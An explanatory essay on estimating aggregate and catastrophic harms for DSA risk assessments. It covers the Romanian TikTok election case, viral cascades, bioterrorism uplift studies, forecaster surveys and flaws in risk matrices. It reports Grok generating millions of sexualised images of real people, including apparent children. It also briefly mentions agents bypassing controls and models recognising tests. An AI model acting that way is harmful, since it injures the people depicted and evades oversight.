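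These points make the Russian explanation look much less secure than it did when the court ruled, but they do not show that nothing happened. TikTok answered the Commission in the first half of December. According to VIGINUM, it later disclosed that it had acted against a network of 27,199 fake accounts aimed at Romania, which mostly posted comments. That number is close to the one in the intelligence notes, but the network mainly promoted another party, the Alliance for the Union of Romanians, and Georgescu only "to a lesser extent", so it may well be a different set of accounts. Money from the Liberals would explain the paid videos but not the fake accounts.

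There was also at least one large domestic donor. According to VSquare, prosecutors have charged Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman, with 265 counts of bribing voters, with bribes totaling $879,000. European Interest's *In a harsh response to the US* reports that Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun, told the committee that its report only partially reflected the response of one private company and was not a legal assessment.

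The sponsor's nationality matters less for a risk assessment under the DSA than it did to the court or the committee, because Article 34 covers deliberate manipulation of the service, whoever does it. An assessor most needs to know whether views led to votes, and the evidence is weak both for and against an effect. VIGINUM accepts that a candidate's prominence online is not enough to explain votes for him. The last polls before the election put Georgescu at 10.6 percent, less than half his eventual share. The gap could reflect a campaign that worked or real support that pollsters had missed.

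If the campaign took 2,743 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it decided who came second. It seems quite likely that a campaign seen tens of millions of times had an uneven effect of that size, in one direction or the other. It is much less certain whether the campaign supplied the few hundred thousand votes that Georgescu needed for his own place.

### An investigation slower than the election

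The Commission acted quickly at first. According to the DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, it sent TikTok a formal request for information on 29 November 2024 and a data preservation order on 5 December, and opened formal proceedings on 17 December. The proceedings concern TikTok's recommendation systems, its handling of political advertising, and whether it took enough account of regional and linguistic features of national elections. If the Commission's suspicions are right, TikTok broke Articles 34 and 35, which require it to assess and reduce systemic risks, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*.

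The case was still open more than a year later. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) quotes two Romanian members of the European Parliament who called the Commission's slowness "a danger to democracy". The Commission has since issued preliminary findings against TikTok on other subjects. One set is about addictive design, and another, reported in the European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (July 2026), is about the accounts of minors.

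Meanwhile, Romania had voted again in May 2025, after the electoral authority barred Georgescu from running. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* found 323 TikTok accounts impersonating candidates or parties in the five weeks before the rerun. Findings that arrive after an election are too late to give anyone the run-off they should have had.

### When one harmful event causes the next

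A harmful post can also lead other people to write similar ones. If each post prompts r further posts on average, and r stays below 1, 100 original posts lead to a total of 100 ÷ (1 − r). At r = 0.5 the total is 200, and at r = 0.9 it is 1,000. At r = 1 or more, the number keeps growing until users lose interest or the company steps in.

Past counts already include the copies, so they give the right total for last year, but they are a poor guide to the effect of a change. Lowering r from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total, from 1,000 posts to 500. A small increase, perhaps from a new button that makes copying easier, can take r past 1.

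Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced the best-known burst of this kind. At the end of December 2025, X made it easy to have Grok alter pictures other people had posted, and users began asking it to undress the women in them. Grok posted the results publicly, so each picture showed other users what they could ask for.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The daily rates are closer than the totals, at about 270,000 and 200,000, and the Center also counted images of men and children. Its figure for children is less certain because the Center extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images. That figure must rest on only about 100 pictures,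 so the sampling error alone is around 20 percent either way.

X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 and tightened it further within days. On 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU.

The total harm from the Grok images can be estimated by adding up the harm from each one. Each picture injures the person in it, so 3 million pictures are, very roughly, 3 million times as bad as one. But nobody could have forecast that total from the previous year's count, because the feature did not exist then. Frequent events are easy to predict when many unconnected causes produce them, but the Grok images all had a single cause, and their number rose and fell with it.

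Ordinary sampling would detect such a burst late. The example provider's invented total of 100 million harmful views a year is about 274,000 a day. Suppose it launches a feature that adds 2,740 harmful views on the first day, and the number doubles every three days. After a week the feature adds about 13,800 views a day, 5 percent of the usual figure. That rise is too small to detect, because a prevalence estimate from 100,000 labelled views has a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 percent. After two weeks the increase is about 25 percent and barely detectable. After 30 days the feature adds 2.8 million views a day, ten times the usual amount. The provider would catch the rise in the first week if it counted harmful items from the new feature separately.

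### Damage that makes the next harm worse

Small harms can also weaken the people and institutions that would resist a later one. VIGINUM counts voters' loss of trust in the electoral process among the main harms of the Romanian campaign, and the annulment may have added to that loss. The Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards* (2025) is the notice that accompanied an opinion by the Venice Commission, its advisory body on constitutional law. According to the notice, the Commission accepts that courts may annul elections where irregularities "may have affected the outcome", which is itself a threshold test, but it did not examine the facts of the Romanian case. The Commission wants annulment kept for exceptional cases and warned that cancelled elections can breed mistrust and lower turnout, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections*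 (2025). In Romania, about 53 percent voted in the first round of the rerun, slightly more than in November.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies this mechanism to the extreme case of existential risk, usually defined as the possibility of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Most writers on AI picture this as one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources it needs for some goal of its own. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it would once have survived triggers its collapse.

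The decisive and accumulative cases differ in where the harm starts, how it spreads and how fast. In the decisive case, a single system reaches nearly everything at once and nothing restrains it. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each damage one part of society, such as the labour market or the news, which makes the other parts more fragile.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI-made falsehoods have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has destroyed almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any news source riot, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

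One objection Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, so even a terrible breakdown need not be existential. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 showed. This only partly answers the objection, because the connected world also recovered from Covid-19, with the help of vaccines that the same connections made possible.

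The other objection is that nobody can track the combined effect of so many disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the model's complexity is a strength because it directs attention to early warning signs and critical thresholds. But the paper leaves others to identify the thresholds, and it lists the warning signs among its open questions. An assessor cannot yet use the hypothesis to estimate a probability, or even to tell whether this year was worse than last.

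Another difficulty is that the scenario's collapse begins with a simultaneous attack on the power supply of three continents, which would be a rare catastrophe in any year. Accumulated damage determines how severe the attack's effects are, and perhaps makes the attack more likely. On this reading, the hypothesis is about how aggregate harm and rare catastrophe interact. That claim is more modest than the claim that small harms can end civilisation, and easier to defend.

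Suppose, again with invented figures, that years of false health stories on the example provider's service have made people less willing to follow official advice, so that the 1-in-10,000 attack would kill 120,000 people instead of 100,000. Expected deaths rise by 20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2 a year. The false stories contribute to those two deaths as much as the attack does, but separate assessments of the two risks would probably both miss them. The content team counts injuries to users, and the model-testing team looks at what the model can help an attacker do.

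Small harms can also make society more resilient. People who have been fooled may become harder to fool, and companies build defences after a scandal. For example, TikTok announced a team of 120 experts for the Romanian elections. An assessor who assumes that every small harm weakens society is guessing at the direction of the effect as well as its size.

### What to look for before adding up

The quickest check is whether the outcome changes abruptly once a total passes a threshold, as it does in elections, bank runs and hospitals with a fixed number of beds. If so, the assessor estimates how far the total is from the threshold, at least as a range, and compares that margin with how much the harm could plausibly change the total. In November 2024, polls would have shown TikTok that the places in Romania's presidential run-off were not settled. That was enough to justify closer monitoring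 of Romanian-language content in the country for a few weeks, however common false content was that year.

The next step is to check whether the events are independent. Signs that they are not include copies of earlier posts, case counts that double within days, dormant accounts that become active together, and a single feature behind most of the cases. All of these can be found in a company's logs. Yearly averages hide them, but daily counts for each new feature, and for each country close to an election, would show most of them.

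It is harder to tell whether a harm weakens the ability to deal with the next one. The assessor can at least ask who would have to respond to a crisis, such as electoral authorities, doctors or the company's own moderators, and whether the harm targets them or people's trust in them. For example, a false story that a polling station has moved makes some people miss their chance to vote, while a false story that the electoral authority rigs the count may stop no one from voting this year but make the authority's next true announcement harder to believe.

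If all the checks are negative, the assessor can multiply and add, and should not invent a crisis to make a daily harm look more important. The checks will usually be negative for videos about starvation diets, but not for a dangerous challenge that teenagers film and copy from one another. If any check is positive, the yearly sum is still a fair estimate for an ordinary year, but the assessor should record the crisis as a separate outcome with its own probability and severity. For an election harm, the severity is that of changing who wins a presidency or a parliament. The probability may be a few percent, as in the calculation with two evenly matched candidates, even when the harm from each view is too small to measure.

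## Estimating a catastrophe that has not happened

The example provider has no past attacks to count, so it needs some other basis for its hypothetical 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack. The years without an attack are weak evidence about that chance.

### What a quiet record can show

If an attack has the same probability p every year, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. With 95 percent confidence, a quiet record rules out any p that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit lies where pn equals 3:

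highest plausible p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The same rule gave the ceiling of 0.003 percent for a sample of 100,000 views with no harmful one in it. Reviewers can label another 100,000 views next month, but the record of attacks grows by only one year each year. Showing that the annual attack probability is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years without an attack, and fifty such years would rule out only rates above 6 percent. ChatGPT has been public for four years. The approximation is too rough for a record that short, and the exact formula puts the ceiling at 53 percent a year.

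Pooling records across companies is of limited help. If ten companies each ran one equally dangerous model, each calendar year would add ten model-years to the record, and the wait would fall to 3,000 years. But companies replace their models every few months, so nearly all of that record would come from models no longer in use.

Ten years without a catastrophe are about 90 percent likely if the yearly chance is 1 in 100, and 99.9 percent likely if it is 1 in 10,000. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should, after those ten years, favour the lower one by about 1.1 to 1.

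Aviation regulators face the same difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the US rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 aircraft-years. Under the rule of three, showing that a new design meets this limit would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, more than any manufacturer can fly. Engineers instead estimate how often each part fails and calculate how often the failures coincide, an approach that AI risk assessors have borrowed.

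### Splitting the scenario into steps

Murray and colleagues calculate a risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the resulting harm. Experts estimate each factor first for attackers without AI and then for attackers with a model of a given ability. A computer draws random values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, repeating this many thousands of times to produce a distribution of yearly harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by the same group, applies the method to cyberattacks and reports expected yearly damage in dollars.

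*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six factors: the number of people of a given background, the share with the necessary skill, the share whom nobody stops, the share who would try, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the deaths that follow. Without advanced AI, the estimated yearly probability is 0.15 percent, with about 2,000 expected deaths. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the estimates rise to 1.0 percent and 14,000 deaths. The 90 percent ranges for the two probabilities are wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 percent and 0.15 to 13 percent. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

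The exercise is useful even to someone who distrusts the totals. In Righetti's model, AI increases the number of people capable of an attack about elevenfold but the probability of an attack only sevenfold, because the newly capable people are less likely to try. An assessor who disagrees about how likely they are to try can change that assumption and recalculate the probability.

Multiplying the pass rates of an attack's steps can give a badly wrong estimate if the steps are connected. In an invented attack with five steps, each of which attackers pass 10 percent of the time, multiplying gives a success rate of 1 in 100,000. Suppose instead that a tenth of the attackers are skilled and pass each step 90 percent of the time, while the others almost never pass any. The average pass rate per step is still about 10 percent, but the skilled attackers complete all five steps 59 percent of the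 time, so the overall success rate is about 1 in 17, some 6,000 times the first estimate.

A capable AI model may connect the steps in this way, since a model that is good at one tends to be good at the others. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and find that most current risk models assume the steps are independent, which is rarely justified. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking for the probability of each step given success at the earlier ones, but they leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of people who try.

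The other weakness is that assessors can split up only the scenarios they have thought of. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds. A lower bound may be enough to show that a safeguard is worthwhile, but it cannot show that a model is safe.

### Testing what the model can do

Some of the numbers in such a calculation should depend on how capable the model is, which companies measure with standard sets of tasks. These tests are inexpensive, repeatable and easy to compare. They show whether a model has an ability, but not how many people would use it to do harm or how often they would succeed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain leading to harm.

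Tests also tend to be tidier than the work they represent. In November 2026 OpenAI published 100 routine laboratory tasks, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, partly because older tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers and so may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also noted that a test no longer separates models once most of them score near the top, that developers can train towards it, and that a model may recognise that it is being tested.

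### Testing what people can do with it

A controlled uplift study comes closer to answering the question. Researchers randomly assign people to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone, then compare how many succeed. Two studies from February 2026 had very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people without a background in biology on eight sets of computer tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In the other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 beginners eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete laboratory tasks that resemble parts of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Pooling the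 results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The laboratory trial could not have ruled out that AI helped, although its result is often read as showing no benefit. So few people finished that the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI had roughly tripled the success rate. People with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps.

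A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two results and suggests that AI may help much more with analysis on a screen than with physical work. Wrong advice from the AI models probably explains part of the gap. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. The models in the trial were out of date before its result appeared, and the paper reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes. It tested the newer models' advice but not people using it, so the size of today's effect is unknown.

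Most other trials are far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes in its comparison two laboratory trials from 2025, with eight and ten participants. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection describes a small trial of its new model, Beam, that involved no laboratory work. The result was not statistically significant, and one participant was a marked outlier. Reflection concluded that neither Beam nor the comparison model offers novices material help. That conclusion does not follow, because a small trial, like a short quiet record, would probably show nothing even if the effect were real.

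Reflection's trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model, and not with the internet alone. That is a fair way to measure what one release adds, but if every company compares its new model with the latest one available, each increase can look small while the total grows.

### Asking forecasters

Even a perfect uplift study would supply only one factor in the calculation. It cannot measure how many people want to start an epidemic, so assessors ask people to estimate that number and the overall probability.

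The main survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert gave 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. In a separate scenario where AI gave half of all non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, the median was 1.25 percent, and it fell to 0.4 percent if companies and suppliers of genetic material adopted strong safeguards.

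Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. On the experts' own answers, the yearly risk should then have been nearer 1.5 percent than 0.3. Some months later, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a very similar question to 77 forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was again 0.3 percent. The panel and the wording differed somewhat, but people seem readier to say that a development would raise their estimate of a risk than to raise the estimate when it happens.

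The forecasters in this second survey also predicted the result of the laboratory trial before it was known, which allowed a rare check on their accuracy. Their median forecast for the group with AI was a success rate of 27 percent, five times the true figure. The virologists did worst, with a median of 40 percent, and the superforecasters did best, with 16 percent. So forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. We can't tell from either mistake whether their estimate of the risk of an epidemic is too high or too low.

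The forecasters disagreed widely about the yearly risk of an outbreak. A quarter put it at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Their estimates also became much more similar. That may reflect the evidence, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, and people who compare answers tend to agree more whether or not they are right.

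Experts are also scarce. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert to fill in a single risk model, so they tried having AI models act as experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that using AI to estimate the danger of AI is circular, which would matter most if a model had an incentive to understate the danger.

### Counting near misses

Airlines and chemical plants record near misses, events that almost became disasters, to learn about disasters they have not had. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* are likewise expected to consider near misses as well as serious incidents when they identify risks. For loss of control, near misses would include cases where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) act against their instructions or bypass the controls on them.

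A simple count of near misses does not lower the upper limit on the yearly risk of catastrophe. If the example provider records 50 near misses a year for ten years, and none of the 500 becomes a catastrophe, then by the rule of three the chance that any one near miss becomes a catastrophe is below 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6 percent. At 50 near misses a year, the yearly risk is then below about 30 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe give the same limit, 3 ÷ 10, because the number of near misses cancels out.

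The invented company can learn from near misses if it records how far each one got. If 10,000 people a year asked its model for dangerous help, 100 got past its refusals, and 2 of those also got past its account checks, the company could use this data to estimate how often people get past each safeguard and notice if those rates changed. Experts would need to judge only the likelihood of the later steps, which the company cannot see.

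Jackson and colleagues find that near misses for catastrophic AI risks are poorly documented, and that incident records rarely show what the AI contributed. Companies also find more near misses when they look harder, so a rising count can mean better monitoring, and a company can lower its count by looking less.

### Why uncertainty raises the average

None of these methods yields a single probability. An honest assessor at the example provider might say only that the yearly chance of an attack lies somewhere between one in a million and one in a hundred, with each tenfold band equally likely. The midpoint on that scale is 1 in 10,000, the invented figure used so far. The mean is much higher:

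mean = (0.01 − 0.000001) ÷ ln(10,000) ≈ 0.00109, or about 1 in 920

At 100,000 deaths per attack, that is 109 expected deaths a year, against 10 at the midpoint.

| Yearly chance of an attack (invented) | Expected deaths a year, averaged over the band |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 39 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 391 |
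| All four bands, equally likely | 109 |

The reason is that the possible errors are unequal. If the true probability is a tenth of the midpoint, expected deaths fall by 9, from 10 to 1, but if it is ten times the midpoint, they rise by 90. The top band supplies nine-tenths of the mean, so evidence that could rule it out is the most valuable. The mean of the other three bands is about 14 deaths. Ruling out the bottom band instead would raise the estimate to about 145.

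A fair comparison has to treat content harm the same way. Its plausible range of 1 to 100 death-equivalents a year, spread evenly by order of magnitude, has a mean of about 21, roughly twice its midpoint of 10. The mean for the attack risk is about eleven times its midpoint because its range covers four orders of magnitude instead of two. Although the two risks have equal midpoints, the attack risk's mean is about five times larger, purely because assessors know less about it.

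### When the largest disasters dominate

The estimate so far is based on every attack killing exactly 100,000 people. Real disasters vary in size, and epidemics have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme ones are likely enough to dominate the average. Whether extreme disasters dominate depends on how fast disasters become rarer as they grow. If events ten times as deadly are a hundred times as rare, the small ones account for most of the deaths. If they are only five times as rare, each tenfold increase in size adds twice as many expected deaths as the one before.

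If attacks followed that second pattern and came in four hypothetical sizes of 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million deaths, 80 percent would be of the smallest size. The average would still be about 120,000 deaths, with more than half of that coming from the largest size, which would make up less than 1 percent of attacks. An average calculated from a dozen such attacks would probably include none of the largest and so be far too low.

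Most of the methods Righetti used to estimate deaths from past natural epidemics gave an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people cut that to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Such epidemics are a tiny fraction of cases, and there are hardly any historical examples from which to judge how common they are. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates heavy-tailed risks, because their experts give a range for the average outcome and not for the worst ones. They recommend modelling the extremes separately.

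### Invented precision or a hidden estimate

A sceptic can object that the mean of 1 in 920 depends on the ends of a range that somebody chose. Moving the upper end from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 would raise expected deaths from 109 to about 870, and no test, trial or survey described here could show which upper end is right. Righetti's central figure of 0.15 percent lies in a range that spans a factor of 70. Righetti also notes that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached opposite conclusions. Jackson and colleagues warn that a more detailed model may give a "false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor, and that nobody can check the result against events that have not occurred. The sceptic concludes that giving a number is worse than admitting ignorance, because readers remember the number and forget the range.

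A company that declines to estimate the chance of an attack still has to decide how much to spend on preventing one. Suppose a safeguard costing €2 million a year would eliminate the example provider's attack risk, and the company values preventing a death at €5 million. At that value, an attack would do €500 billion of harm. If the company rejects the safeguard as too expensive, it is acting as though the yearly chance of an attack were below 1 in 250,000. That figure is well below every survey median and model result above, but the company did not have to defend it because nobody wrote it down.

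Refusing to estimate a probability hides an estimate only if the decision depends on weighing costs against expected harm. A company might instead follow a rule that needs no probability, such as a risk tier. Someone could also accept that refusals hide estimates and still think that the published figures are too precise. Most of the sceptics' complaints are about single numbers without ranges, and these complaints are much weaker when the assessor reports the range, explains what sets its upper end and shows how the answer changes with it.

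Some uses of risk estimates also need less accuracy than others. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models may disagree about total damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order, which is enough to decide what to do first. Deciding that a risk is low enough to accept is much harder because it requires a defensible upper bound. The example provider would therefore record the attack risk as between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100, with a mean of about 1 in 920, and note that nearly all of the mean depends on whether probabilities above 1 in 1,000 are credible.

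## Scoring both kinds of harm by likelihood times severity

The example provider now has a range for each of its two invented risks. A real company has dozens more to rank. It usually assigns each one a likelihood category and a severity category, then looks up the single rating for that pair in a table called a risk matrix.

### Building a matrix

Wall (2011) describes the procedure in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*. Experts choose a row for how likely the event is and a column for how bad it would be. Each row and column has a number, and a formula combines the two into a score. Colours from green to red show which scores matter most.

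In a US Army matrix that Wall reproduces, likelihood runs from 1 (almost never) to 5 (almost certain) and severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). Each cell's score is 0.4 times the likelihood plus 0.6 times the severity, and Wall finds no explanation for these weights. An almost certain event of marginal severity scores 3.2 (orange), while a catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8 (yellow).

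Most organisations multiply the likelihood score by the severity score. This looks like a calculation of expected harm, but the scores are only labels for ordered categories. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, compares them to school grades or places in a race, which show who did better but not by how much. The runner in fourth place did not take twice as long as the runner in second. Writing "high" as 3 and "moderate" as 2 makes a product of 6 look reasonable, even though the words themselves can't be multiplied.

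### The scales platforms use

The DSA gives no scale for severity or probability, and Google (2025) writes in its latest assessment that it built its method "absent regulatory guidance". *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compares the methods in the social media companies' 2024 reports.

| Company | What counts towards severity | Levels of severity |
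| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | scope, remediability | none |
| Meta | scope, nature of the impact, group affected | 5 |
| TikTok | scope, scale, nature of the impact, group affected | 5 |
| X | scope, scale, remediability | 5 |

Remediability is how far the harm can be undone. LinkedIn also has five levels of severity, Pinterest has four and Snapchat has three. For probability, LinkedIn, TikTok and X have four levels, Snapchat has three, and Google again has none.

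TikTok and X (2025) define "scope" and "scale" differently. TikTok uses "scope" for the number of people affected and "scale" for a range from harm to individuals to harm to society. X uses "scope" for the gravity of the harm, especially to vulnerable groups, and "scale" for how many EU users the content reaches. X's "scale" is close to TikTok's "scope".

X estimates probability from the number of times it enforced its rules in each area over the past year. That number rises when a company moderates more, even if users post nothing worse. The method also poorly suits rare catastrophes, since there are no past enforcement actions against an attack that has never happened. By contrast, a frequent harm's volume can raise its probability score, and its reach can raise its severity score.

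Companies also divide and rate their risks differently. Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, reports that Meta identified 19 problem areas, split them into 122 risks and rated each one numerically. Google rated 40 risks in the same round but published no table of scores. TikTok took its risks almost directly from the wording of the DSA, subdivided only illegal content, and rated risks only after accounting for its safeguards.

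These differences make it impossible to compare ratings across companies. In the reports that Watolla examined, Pinterest gave illegal content as a whole a probability of 2 out of 4 ("possible") and a severity of 3 out of 4, which came to a medium risk before safeguards. Facebook put child sexual abuse material in tier 5, hate speech in tier 4 and copyright infringement in tier 2. We can't conclude from these ratings that Pinterest has less illegal content than Facebook. Some illegal content surely appears every day on any service with tens of millions of users, so "possible" cannot be an estimate of whether any appears.

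Outsiders often can't see the severity and likelihood behind a rating. ECNL (2026), a group that works on civil society law, notes that TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights "Medium" without giving either. Comparing reports over time doesn't help much either. Two other campaign groups found that inconsistent formats limited comparison in the first round of reports, and, according to Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), the second round brought little substantive change.

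### The example provider's scores

Suppose the example provider uses a five-by-five matrix with these invented scales:

| Level | Chance of the event in a year | Severity of the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | below 1 in 100 | minor injury to one person |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | serious injury to one person |
| 3 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 | 1 to 9 deaths |
| 4 | 1 in 2 to 9 in 10 | 10 to 999 deaths |
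| 5 | above 9 in 10 | 1,000 deaths or more |

Serious injuries from harmful content are certain to happen every year, so content harm scores 5 × 2 = 10. The attack has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and would kill 100,000 people, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5. The expected harm of the two is equal, but under Krisper's example cut-offs, where 1 to 5 is low and 6 to 10 is medium, the provider would report content harm as a medium risk and the attack as a low one.

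If the chance of an attack rose tenfold to 1 in 1,000, expected deaths would rise to 100 a year, but the score would still be 5 because the lowest band covers everything below 1 in 100. The provider's whole range for the attack, from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100, lies in that band, although expected deaths across it run from 0.1 to 1,000 a year. Narrowing the range with a risk model, laboratory trial or survey of forecasters would not change the score. Experts who choose a row by its verbal label would probably choose the same row, since people tend to treat probabilities below about 5 percent as zero, according to research that Wall cites.

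The top likelihood band is just as wide. Once a service causes about three serious injuries a year on average, the chance of at least one in a given year is above 9 in 10. The provider could cut its injuries from 1,000 a year to 3, and content harm would still score 10.

The scores also depend on how the levels are numbered, and Krisper lists several numberings. If the levels run from 0 to 4, content harm scores 4 × 1 = 4 and the attack scores 0 × 4 = 0, as if it posed no risk. If they are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, content harm scores 32 and the attack scores 16. Adding the original level numbers instead of multiplying them gives 7 for content harm and 6 for the attack.

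A bigger problem for aggregate harm is deciding what counts as one event. The score of 10 treats a single injury as the event. If the provider treats the whole year's injuries as one event, their total of 10 death-equivalents has severity 4, and the score doubles to 5 × 4 = 20. Both readings are defensible. The international standards body ISO lists this among the method's limits, noting that users cannot define how many low risks are equivalent to a medium one, which is largely what assessing aggregate harm requires (quoted in Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*).

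### Cox's results

The best-known critique of the method, risk analyst Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10 percent. Very different risks often get the same rating, and a smaller risk sometimes gets a higher rating than a larger one.

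Krisper retells one of Cox's examples of a reversed ranking. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks would arguably count as frequent, but the one-ounce leak would rate medium because its severity is negligible, while the 10-pound leak would rate high. The small leaks, a simple case of aggregate harm, add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one, so anyone following the ratings would first fix the machine that leaks less.

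Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains this geometrically. On a matrix where severity increases from left to right and probability from bottom to top, all the points with the same expected harm lie on a curve that falls from upper left to lower right, because a more severe event has the same expected harm only if it is less likely. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve cuts through the cells instead of following their edges.

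When two neighbouring cells have different ratings, the curve of equal expected harm through the midpoint of their shared edge has part of the lower-rated cell above it and part of the higher-rated cell below it. Some risks with the lower rating are therefore larger than some with the higher rating. Redrawing the grid changes where these errors occur but cannot remove them. The example provider's two risks have equal expected harm, but the matrix scores them differently because they lie far apart on the same curve.

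Cox also set three conditions for a matrix that makes as few such errors as possible: every red risk must be larger than every green one, a small change must not move a risk straight from green to red, and equal risks should share a colour as far as a grid allows. He proved that in any matrix meeting all three, the whole left column and the whole bottom row must be green. The left column holds the mildest harms, however often they happen, and the bottom row holds the least likely events, however many people they would kill. So a company that followed Cox's conditions would rate a very mild aggregate harm and a rare catastrophe as low risks before looking at any evidence.

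### When the ratings are worse than a coin toss

Cox's harshest result concerns risks whose frequency falls as their severity rises. For these, he wrote, a matrix can be "worse than useless". Vatanpour and colleagues set out his example, which uses a matrix of only four cells. Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each axis splits at 0.5. A risk that is low on both counts rates low, one that is high on both rates high, and the other two cells rate medium. Frequency then depends on severity:

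frequency = z − severity

With z = 0.75, for instance, the risks look like this:

| Severity | Frequency | Risk (frequency × severity) | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | low |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | medium |

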